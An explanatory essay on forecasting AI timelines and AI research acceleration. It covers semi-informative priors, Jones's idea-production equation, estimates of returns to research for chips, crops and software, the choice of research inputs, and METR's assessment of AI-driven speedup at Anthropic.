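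Another objection is that AI research isn't a series of comparable trials. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, and each advance makes others possible. One academic reviewer made this objection, arguing that the inputs would need recalculating after every breakthrough and that a war or a government hostile to AI would also change the odds. The reviewer called the report the most serious attempt of its kind they had seen but wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions.

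Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. He replies that a forecaster can choose a later start date, or require several independent tasks for AGI and give each its own series of trials. He tried the second option while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century of research at 25%. The calendar forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring several tasks makes success very unlikely in the early decades, so more of the 25% falls in the later ones.

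But this works only if the forecaster doesn't know how many tasks remain. If the forecaster knew in 2020 that three independent tasks were unsolved, and each had the 20% chance that Laplace's rule gives, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.8%. Davidson deliberately excluded such knowledge. He also argued, without claiming to have proved it, that using a different reasonable model with comparable inputs would change the forecast by less than a factor of two. That gives some reassurance about the overall figure, but the whole adjustment for the growth of AI research, from 4.2% to 7.9%, is also less than a factor of two.

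A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary that Epoch AI published in 2022, denied that a "first trial" was a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. Reading X as a median partly answers this objection, since the claim that AGI had even odds of taking more than 300 years is at least meaningful. The median is still a guess about one unprecedented project, based on a handful of others.

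In *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Nuño Sempere suspected that Davidson's (2021) framework counted the same evidence twice. Davidson set a low first-trial probability because AGI is highly ambitious, then lowered the forecast again because of 64 years of failure. But perhaps people consider AGI ambitious only because of those failures. Before them, the organisers of the 1956 workshop had hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in two months.

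Davidson answered that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate nearly all work, and that even his examples of fast technological progress took more than 50 years on average. He conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his range too low. This problem would affect any starting probability chosen after the fact, whether the trials are years or researcher-years.

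### What has changed since 2021

Davidson's cautious case assumed that spending on a single training run would reach $100 million by 2036, but developers have already spent more than that. The framework has no simple rule for whether this should raise or lower the forecast. Trials that he expected over 16 years have happened sooner, and because they haven't produced AGI, they count as failures. But if spending keeps growing, there will also be more trials before 2036 than the cautious case assumed.

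Those failures imply different things under different assumptions about the spread of difficulty. Suppose the largest run reaches 10^26 operations without producing AGI. Under the even spread between 10^21 and 10^41, the chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds rises from 4.5% to 5%, because fewer possibilities remain. Under Davidson's main rule, every failure lowers the chance that the next trial succeeds.

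The record of failure is also longer now. In the calendar version, with 70 years of failure by the end of 2026 and ten years left, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/380, or 2.6%. Davidson calculated that his overall estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if nobody built AGI by 2025. Lifland and colleagues, who follow what AI systems can do, moved their forecasts sharply in the opposite direction. Davidson's framework doesn't count partial success, so a year in which AI systems learn to do most of a researcher's job lowers the forecast as much as a year in which they learn nothing.

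## The view that difficulty can be measured from progress and effort

Economists who study research count partial success, which Davidson's framework leaves out. They track a quantity that changes every year, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the yield of an acre of farmland or the speed at which a program solves a standard problem. They compare its growth with the growth of the research effort behind it. This can provide evidence about difficulty long before anyone reaches the milestone being forecast.

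### The law of motion

Most of this work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy:

growth rate of A = θ × I^p × A^(−b)

Here A is the level of the technology, I is the research input in a given year, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes how growth changes when more people work at the same time. If p is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If p is 0.5, they produce 41% more, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent b describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. With the same researchers, percentage growth stays the same if b is 0 and halves each time the technology doubles if b is 1.

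When p is 1 and the technology has improved far beyond its starting point, A is proportional to E^(1/b), so each doubling of cumulative effort produces 1/b doublings of the technology. That is two doublings if b is 0.5 and a third of a doubling if b is 3. Kwa's logarithmic returns have a similar form, but each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the chance of success instead of multiplying the technology by a fixed factor.

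### What steady growth leaves open

Suppose that research input grows at a constant rate g and the technology at a constant rate g_A. The left side of Jones's equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. But I^p grows at a rate of p × g while A^(−b) shrinks at a rate of b × g_A, and the two can cancel only if

p × g = b × g_A, which means that g_A / g = p / b = r

The ratio r is the returns to research. If it is 2, a 1% increase in cumulative effort improves the technology by 2%. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit this equation, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out that if growth is perfectly steady, researchers can estimate r but learn nothing more about p or b.

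If a field's input doubles every two years and its technology doubles every year, r is 2. One explanation is that p is 1 and b is 0.5, so researchers don't get in each other's way but progress gets harder fairly quickly. Another is that p is 0.2 and b is 0.1, so extra researchers add little but progress hardly gets harder. Both fit the history perfectly. The table shows how much the technology would improve over the next five years under each.

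| Research input over the next five years | p = 1, b = 0.5 | p = 0.2, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every two years | 32 times | 32 times |
| Stops growing | 7 times | 20 times |
| Jumps tenfold at once, then doubles every two years | 2,300 times | 160 times |

After the tenfold jump in input, the technology's growth rate immediately rises tenfold under the first pair of exponents and by only 58% under the second. Under both pairs, the technology eventually becomes 100 times (10^2) better than it would have been without the jump. After five years, it is 71 times better under the first pair but only 5 times better under the second. So r determines the eventual effect of a change in input, while p and b determine how long that effect takes.

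This is much the same problem as with the dates of conjectures, where steadily growing effort also made it hard to tell how success depends on effort. A sharp rise or fall in research input would help to separate p from b, if it had nothing to do with how promising the field looked. Erdil and colleagues note that the equation has three unknown constants, so an analyst needs at least four measurements of the technology, and many more if progress is noisy. Even a long record may not be enough. In the US data they used, productivity and research input rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of figures were about as informative about the separate exponents as three unrelated observations.

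An experiment could break the connection. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) suggests giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper substitute, in which AI companies ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answer for both would be a direct but subjective estimate of p.

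### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The best-known application of this approach is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided research spending by researchers' wages to get an effective number of researchers. To keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the industry needed more than 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s. An essay in the magazine Asterisk summarizes their other main results. US crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. In the economy as a whole, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

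When a technology grows at a steady rate, growth per researcher falls exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises, whether r is high or low. The 18-fold figure, often quoted as a measure of how much harder chips have become to improve, therefore reflects only how much the number of researchers grew. If the semiconductor industry had hired 100 times as many people and density had still doubled every two years, growth per researcher would have fallen 100-fold. Comparing technologies requires dividing each technology's growth rate by that of its inputs.

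| Technology | Yearly growth in technology | Yearly growth in research input | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% | 7% | 5 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 4% to 8% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.3 |

Growth per researcher fell in every row, but a doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings of chip density and only a fraction of a doubling in crop yields. A forecaster who knew only that "ideas are getting harder to find" would miss this difference.

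These figures are rough, and the one for productivity has a deeper problem. Productivity here means the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to it with random fluctuations added, and got an r of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, assuming that more research doesn't slow progress. The separate exponents were far less certain. They estimated b at 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and p at 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. They couldn't reject a p of zero, which would mean that productivity would have grown just as fast with no increase in researchers. That is hard to believe, but one would need other grounds to reject it.

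The problem may lie in how input is measured. For the whole economy, input is investment in intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. A graduate in 1949 had a very different place in the labour market from one in 2015, and much of that investment may have nothing to do with productivity. Bloom and colleagues knew that matching research to results is hard. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they couldn't assemble a series covering all the relevant research. Their cases are therefore the ones in which input was easiest to measure, and these may not be typical.

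### Estimates for software

Software should be a better guide to AI, and the best data come from Stockfish, a free chess engine. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, so Erdil and colleagues could use the number of tests per day as the research input. To measure progress, they converted gains in playing strength into the extra computing time an older version would need to play as well. They counted a gain of about 99 points of Elo, the standard chess rating, as a doubling of efficiency.

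Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. But fitting the whole series gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simple division failed because progress hadn't settled into steady growth. The estimate of p was only 0.39, and with an exponent that small, Stockfish would need roughly a decade to adjust to its rate of testing, about as long as the entire record. If the fitted equation is right and testing continues to grow at 23%, improvement should eventually slow from 55% to about 19% a year. Even here, it is uncertain whether more testing caused the progress, since developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas.

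For four other kinds of software, only an average rate of improvement was available. The number of different people publishing papers on each subject served as the measure of input.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | r, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
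| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under simple constraints, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

Each row uses a single measurement of progress. The assumed starting distribution for r had a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37, so even one measurement narrowed it a great deal. But one measurement cannot show whether the equation suits the field at all. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the paper, gives more weight to the chess result for this reason.

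The intervals also leave out the largest uncertainty, which is whose work to count. Computer vision improved so quickly that an r of 1.4 implies the number of authors grew about 65% a year. That count included only papers on both computer vision and deep learning (the use of large neural networks), a field that was tiny in 2012. Davidson's central estimate of growth in AI research as a whole was 11% a year. It isn't obvious which count is right, but if researchers across AI contributed to computer vision, r would be more than 8 instead of 1.4.

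### Why an r of 1 matters for AI

The exact value of r matters most if AI systems take over AI research. A more efficient AI system lets a company run more copies on the same computers, so research input would grow in proportion to A. Jones's equation then becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(p−b)

If p is greater than b, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as the technology improves, whereas growth slows down if r is below 1.

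Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The example starts with one researcher. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks and progress speeds up. Problems get harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

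Forethought's best guess is that r for AI software is between about 1 and 4. It started from the estimate for computer vision and a rougher comparison for algorithms in general. In that comparison, efficiency improved by 28% a year while US computer science jobs and degrees grew by about 7%, giving an r of 4. Forethought then allowed for r to be up to twice as high because the data leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and for a further doubling because AI systems also gain new abilities. It lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the amount of computing hardware is fixed, since earlier software progress may have depended on ever larger experiments. This lower range is a judgement, not a statistical interval, and it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

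Even an r below 1 could allow rapid progress for a while. If the first doubling of AI software takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but the software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before. Progress can't speed up forever, because r must fall as software approaches the limits of what a fixed amount of hardware can do.

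Ho and Whitfill repeated the analysis for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of papers as input. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold of 1, but the intervals for the other two fields included values well below 1. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025, which gave an r just under 1. If AI systems replaced the staff while computing power stayed fixed, every estimate would fall to a third of its value under their simplest way of combining the two inputs, and all of them would be below 1.

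Cunningham and colleagues also put r at about 1, because training efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The estimate depends on the measure of efficiency used. Other figures they cite range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of model development. With the same growth in input, these figures imply values of r from 0.4 to 2.1. Some recent algorithms save far more computing power in large models than in small ones, so part of what looks like software progress may depend on growth in computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that this would make historical estimates of r too high for a period in which computing power stopped growing.

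How soon progress would speed up also depends on the separate values of p and b, which can't be estimated from steady growth. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get a p of 1.40 and a b of 1.01. With these values, they calculated that full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, without other bottlenecks. If p were 0.28 and b 0.20, r would still be 1.4, but the same calculation gives more than six years. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they could barely distinguish these cases. In Erdil and colleagues' similar analysis, the 90% interval for p in computer vision ran from 0.3 to 6.

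### Whether ideas are really getting harder to find

Bloom and colleagues conclude from falling growth per researcher that ideas are getting harder to find. One reason to doubt this is that they measure progress in percentages. Going from 1,000 transistors on a chip to 2,000 is the same percentage gain as going from one billion to two billion, but the second adds a million times as many transistors. Between 1971 and 2014, doubling every two years made chips about three million times denser. Measured by the number of transistors added to a chip each year, output per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold over that period.

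For crops, the choice of unit matters much less. Yields rose by about 80% between 1969 and 2009, so a 1.5% gain added about 80% more grain in 2009 than in 1969. Since research grew at least sixfold, the extra grain per researcher still fell by more than two thirds. When growth is steady, absolute gains per researcher rise if r is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

The value of r depends on the unit used to measure technology. Squaring a technology's usual index, for example, would double its growth rate and therefore double r. Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that should eventually grow exponentially when research input does, which narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. For AI, the threshold of 1 has its meaning only if A measures how much research the AI systems can do. In most estimates, A instead measures how little computing power it takes to train a model, and nobody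 knows how closely the two correspond.

Crowding could also explain falling output per researcher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a variant of Jones's equation in which growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers and ideas don't get harder to find. If a country went from 100,000 researchers to two million, growth would rise by only 26%, and growth per researcher would fall 16-fold. Actual productivity growth slowed over a similar expansion, so crowding can't explain all of the fall in output per researcher, but it could explain most of it.

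The essay in Asterisk offers the alternative explanation that ideas may have become harder to sell. It relies mainly on a 2025 paper by Fort and colleagues, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which compared American firms' research spending with their patents. The paper estimated that the average firm's ratio of patents to spending had risen by about 50% since 1977. The data were too variable to confirm a rise, but they showed nothing like the fall that Bloom and colleagues' account would predict. Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, which are worded differently from earlier patents but similarly to later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per dollar as in 1977.

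Yet the stock market value of the average patent fell. The essay attributes this to markets becoming worse at rewarding good ideas. It also describes research which found that individual firms' productivity had grown as fast as before, while less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones. Economy-wide growth could then slow without any decline in research. The essay doesn't establish why markets changed, but suggests that established firms may be blocking competitors, regulation may be keeping new firms out, or investors may have become worse at finding promising firms.

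The evidence casts serious doubt on the figures for the whole economy, though patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Erdil and colleagues note that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. The market explanation also doesn't fit every case. Competition between firms may determine whether a better seed reaches farmers, but it has much less to do with how many transistors the best manufacturer can fit on a chip. The same is true of AI software, where researchers measure efficiency directly on the models they build. For AI, the main doubts are therefore about how to measure progress and input, and how much of the progress depends on growing computing power.

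### From a technology's level to a milestone

To forecast a milestone this way, one can assume that it happens when A reaches some unknown level. Suppose that level is equally likely to lie in any of the next six factors of ten. If the technology triples every year, it covers nearly half a factor of ten, so the chance of reaching the milestone in the first year is about 8%. A technology that grew half as fast would have about a 4% chance. In steady growth, the technology grows at r × g, so

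chance of success per year = c × r × g

where c depends on how widely the possible levels are spread. As with effort, c stays constant under a Pareto distribution and rises over time under an even spread like this one.

This has the same form as the hazard αg that followed from logarithmic returns, with α now equal to c × r. One could at best estimate that product from the dates of solved conjectures. With a continuous measure of progress, one can estimate r before any milestone has been reached, which leaves c as the main unknown. Estimating c still requires either the dates of similar milestones or a judgement about how far away the goal might be.

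When growth continues as before, a forecaster doesn't need r, because r × g is the technology's observed growth rate. For the same reason, a poor count of researchers may have little effect on the forecast. For computer vision, an r of 1.4 with input growth of about 65% gives the same rate of progress as an r above 8 with input growth of 11%. If input growth halves on both measures, the rate of progress eventually halves on both. With a small p, though, that could take many years, and until then a forecast based on r alone would be too pessimistic.

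The choice of effort measure matters when research inputs stop growing in proportion to each other. If the number of human authors levelled off while companies ran ever more AI systems on research, a count of authors would imply that progress should slow down, while a measure that included the AI systems could imply that it should speed up.

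## People, computing power or AI labour: what counts as research input

In AI research, the number of people and the amount of computing power have grown at very different rates. Anyone who corrects a forecast for growth in research input has to choose one of these measures or combine them. The choice can change the estimated difficulty of a milestone by a factor of a hundred.

### How fast each input has grown

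Figures for the whole field are scarce and mostly old, such as Davidson's figure of 11% annual growth in AI papers. Newer estimates exist for companies and computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues collect most of them. The figure for OpenAI's staff comes from Whitfill and colleagues.

| Input | Growth per year | What the figure misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 1.1-fold | Secret work, differences in quality |
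| OpenAI's staff | 1.6-fold | Which staff do research |
| Staff of leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold | Which staff do research, and where they worked before |
| AI chips worldwide | 3.3-fold | How many chips serve customers instead of research |
| Computing power used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold | Experiments and failed attempts |

Paper counts leave out research that companies keep secret, which now includes much of the work on the most capable models. They also give a routine paper the same weight as a breakthrough.

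Counts of people depend on job titles. A statistician who is retitled a machine learning scientist adds one AI researcher to the total, even if the work hasn't changed. If half of a 10% growth rate came from new titles, research would be growing at 5%, and the estimated returns to research would double. Company headcounts include salespeople and lawyers, and they also rise when researchers change employers. A researcher who leaves Google for Anthropic adds to Anthropic's headcount but not to the field's, so a few leading companies can expand much faster than AI research as a whole.

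Chips are easier to count, but many of them are used to serve customers, not for research. Figures for final training runs leave out most of the computing power used for research. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for these runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Companies have published little about how they trained newer models, so estimates since 2024 are uncertain.

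### One rate of progress, several difficulties

Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before. Dividing that progress by the growth of an input gives r, the returns to research. The table also shows how much cumulative effort would have to grow for algorithms to become 100 times as efficient as now, and how long that would take if the input stopped growing today.

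| What counts as input | Growth per year | r | Growth in cumulative effort needed | Years needed if the input stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers worldwide | 1.1-fold | 11.5 | 1.5-fold | 5 |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.6-fold | 2.3 | 7-fold | 13 |
| Staff of leading companies | 2.5-fold | 1.2 | 47-fold | 50 |
| AI chips | 3.3-fold | 0.9 | 150-fold | 120 |

If the inputs keep growing, the improvement takes 4.2 years in every row. The last column assumes that past growth was steady and that doubling the input immediately doubles progress.

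A forecaster who counts only researchers would conclude that algorithms are very easy to improve, and that a worldwide hiring freeze would delay this milestone by only about a year. Another forecaster, looking at the same progress but counting only chips, would expect a freeze on chips to delay it by more than a century. Each attributes all of the progress to one input, including the part that came from the others.

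### Leaving out the equipment

Suppose that research effort depends equally on people and equipment, which economists call research capital. Four times as many people with the same equipment then do only twice as much research, so output per person halves. Someone who counts only people will think that researchers have become less productive or that ideas have become harder to find, when the researchers may be as capable as ever but have less equipment each.

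Leaving capital out of research input makes researchers look less productive than they are when capital grows more slowly than the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their study of chips and crops because they started from research spending, which includes equipment.

In AI the error has mostly gone the other way. Computing power has grown faster than staff, so anyone who measures effort by headcount credits people with work that the machines made possible. If people and chips matter equally, and OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year while chips grew 3.3-fold, then effort grew 2.3-fold a year. The estimate of r falls from 2.3, when effort is measured by staff alone, to 1.3.

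### Weighting each input by its cost

That calculation needs weights, and equal weights were only a guess. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues derive weights from what companies spend.

Suppose a laboratory spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on computing power for experiments. If this is the best way to divide the money, an extra dollar must add the same amount of research whichever it is spent on. Otherwise the laboratory could do more research by moving money from one to the other. Employing 1% more researchers costs $400,000 and running 1% more experiments costs $600,000, so the experiments must add 1.5 times as much. The paper also defines effort so that 1% more of both produces 1% more effort. The weights on researchers and experiments must therefore be 0.4 and 0.6, the same as their shares of spending.

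With a third input, the formula is

growth in effort = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

L stands for human researchers, E for computing power used in experiments, and K for inference compute, the computing power used to run AI systems that do research. Each S is an input's share of spending, and each g is its growth rate. Subtracting growth in the prices of these inputs from growth in total spending gives the same answer, but no standard price index fits AI research, where computing gets cheaper every year and salaries don't.

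Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experimental computing power have each roughly tripled every year. They leave out inference compute because they have no data on it, though it was probably small until companies began using AI agents to write code. If both remaining inputs triple, effort triples whatever their weights, which gives an r of 1 without requiring the spending shares, which outsiders don't know.

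The spending shares matter if staff grew more slowly than computing power. If staff grow 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, and computing power triples, effort grows 2.4-fold a year when staff account for a third of spending and 2-fold when they account for two thirds. The corresponding values of r are 1.2 and 1.6. This range is still much narrower than the 0.9 to 11.5 that came from counting one input at a time.

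The method assumes that companies know which spending produces the most research and that they can buy as much of each input as they want. If the first assumption is wrong, their shares of spending still show what they believe, according to the paper. If the second is wrong, for example because a laboratory can't get enough chips, the laboratory would gain more from extra computing power than its share of spending implies.

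The paper uses its estimate of r to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a new model scores one point higher than its predecessor and makes research 15% more productive, then with an r of 1, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which is worth about one more point. Each improvement leads to a larger one if the productivity gain is above this 15% threshold, and to a smaller one if it is below.

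Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 thought that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, which is below the threshold even using a fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. They add that the gain per point is probably rising.

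But the threshold depends on r, which depends on what counts as research input. The threshold falls from 15% to about 10% if r is 1.6, the weighted estimate, and to about 7% if r is 2.3, the estimate from OpenAI's headcount alone. In the second case, the same 9% would be enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Since the spending shares are unknown, the conclusion that AI hasn't reached this point is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

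### A forecast that counts only computing power

Whitfill and colleagues made a simpler choice in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They started from the observation that METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, and the computing power used for research and training had both grown exponentially at steady rates up to 2025. For OpenAI, the two rates were nearly the same.

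In their model the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with computing power for experiments as the only research input. In steady growth this gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. If both kinds of computing power grow at the same rate g, the right side becomes γ × (1 + r) × g. The history of steady growth implies that γ has stayed constant, so halving g halves the growth of the time horizon.

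To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family used essentially the same algorithms, so differences in ability should come from computing power. One slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They estimated γ at 0.45. With an r of 0.95, taken from Ho and Whitfill's work on OpenAI, the time horizon should grow at 89% of the rate of computing power.

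If growth in OpenAI's computing budget slows as the company projects, agents would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because agents reach that milestone later, so more of the remaining growth happens in the slow period. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays get longer, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

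The paper's weak point is its choice of research input, because two steady trends can't show that one causes the other, and OpenAI's staff was growing as well. The history fits equations in which algorithms depend on computing power, researchers or both, but the forecasts differ. If growth in computing power halves, growth in the time horizon slows by 50% when algorithms depend only on computing power. In the paper's version where researchers also contribute and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the slowdown is about 45%. If algorithms depended only on researchers, it would be just 26%, since only the direct effect of smaller training runs would remain.

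### Whether later data fit

The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues describe begins around 2028, so nobody can yet check the delay. But the model's assumption about the past is already doubtful, because two measures of progress sped up during the period it treats as steady. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in the time horizon also sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

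They roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' greater use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests that developers hadn't concentrated their training on such tasks. Changes in what developers train for can apparently alter the rate of progress even when their inputs grow at the same rate as before.

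METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. A model in which progress follows training compute alone would not predict that speedup. The model of Whitfill and colleagues also includes computing power for experiments, so it could still fit the finding if experiment compute had grown faster. But it leaves out research done by AI systems, which METR considers the likely main cause.

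### AI systems as researchers

A company's headcount doesn't change when its programmers hand most of their work to AI agents, and its total computing power may not change either if the agents use capacity taken from other research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is hard to interpret without the starting share, because a rise from 0.1% to 10% would be a large change in how OpenAI works, while a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% would hardly matter.

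The spending formula would also miss part of such a change. If a company moves computing power from experiments to AI programmers, and neither prices nor its spending change, its measured effort stays the same, even though the AI programmers may be far better than last year's and do much more research with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues include the quality of AI systems as a separate link in their model, but they have almost no direct evidence of how strong that link is.

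One alternative is to measure how much more each researcher gets done. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Survey estimates of the gain range from 1.4-fold for technical workers in general to fourfold in Anthropic's survey.

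One can also work backwards from the speed of progress to the amount of research work behind it, as Cotra (2026) does for Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers and experimental computing power matter equally for improving algorithms, and only the researchers speed up, they must do nine times as much work.

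Cotra allows for uncertainty by assuming that algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's tentative estimate for the present is about ten times as much labour. This is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, but both numbers are uncertain. If labour counted for two thirds of research effort instead of half, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would require only about five times as much labour.

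Here leaving out capital does make researchers look less productive than they are. If Cotra is roughly right, each researcher is doing far more than twice as much as before, but progress has only doubled because the training runs and experiments they depend on haven't sped up with them.

### What METR could separate at Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

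In the main calculation, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

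METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have sped up more than other companies did. In any case, the baseline begins at about the time of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, so METR was not comparing Anthropic's recent progress with an unusually slow period.

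METR separated training compute from everything else using Anthropic's internal figures, but it was much less certain about the remaining causes. The estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is tentative, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than other work.

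Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

One disagreement is about computing power for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for testing ideas. Counting that increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

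labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If both inputs grow 2.5-fold, progress is 2.5 times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AI causing the acceleration. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from that computing power. But a forecaster still has to count computing power and AI labour separately, because a chip shortage or a legal limit on research computing would stop the growth in computing power but not the speedup from AI labour.

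Progress may also have become easier for a while. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that some of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, which produced more progress than people expected from the same effort. Anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up should therefore raise their estimate of the returns to research. Davidson raises his own only a little, because he thinks AI labour probably caused most of the speed-up. He also considers the speed-up evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold back faster researchers, though computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

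These explanations fit the same doubling but lead to different forecasts. If AI labour is the cause, progress could speed up further as the models improve. If Anthropic was giving its researchers more computing power, the faster pace depends on the company continuing to do so. A new training method might provide only a temporary gain.

### What Google could separate

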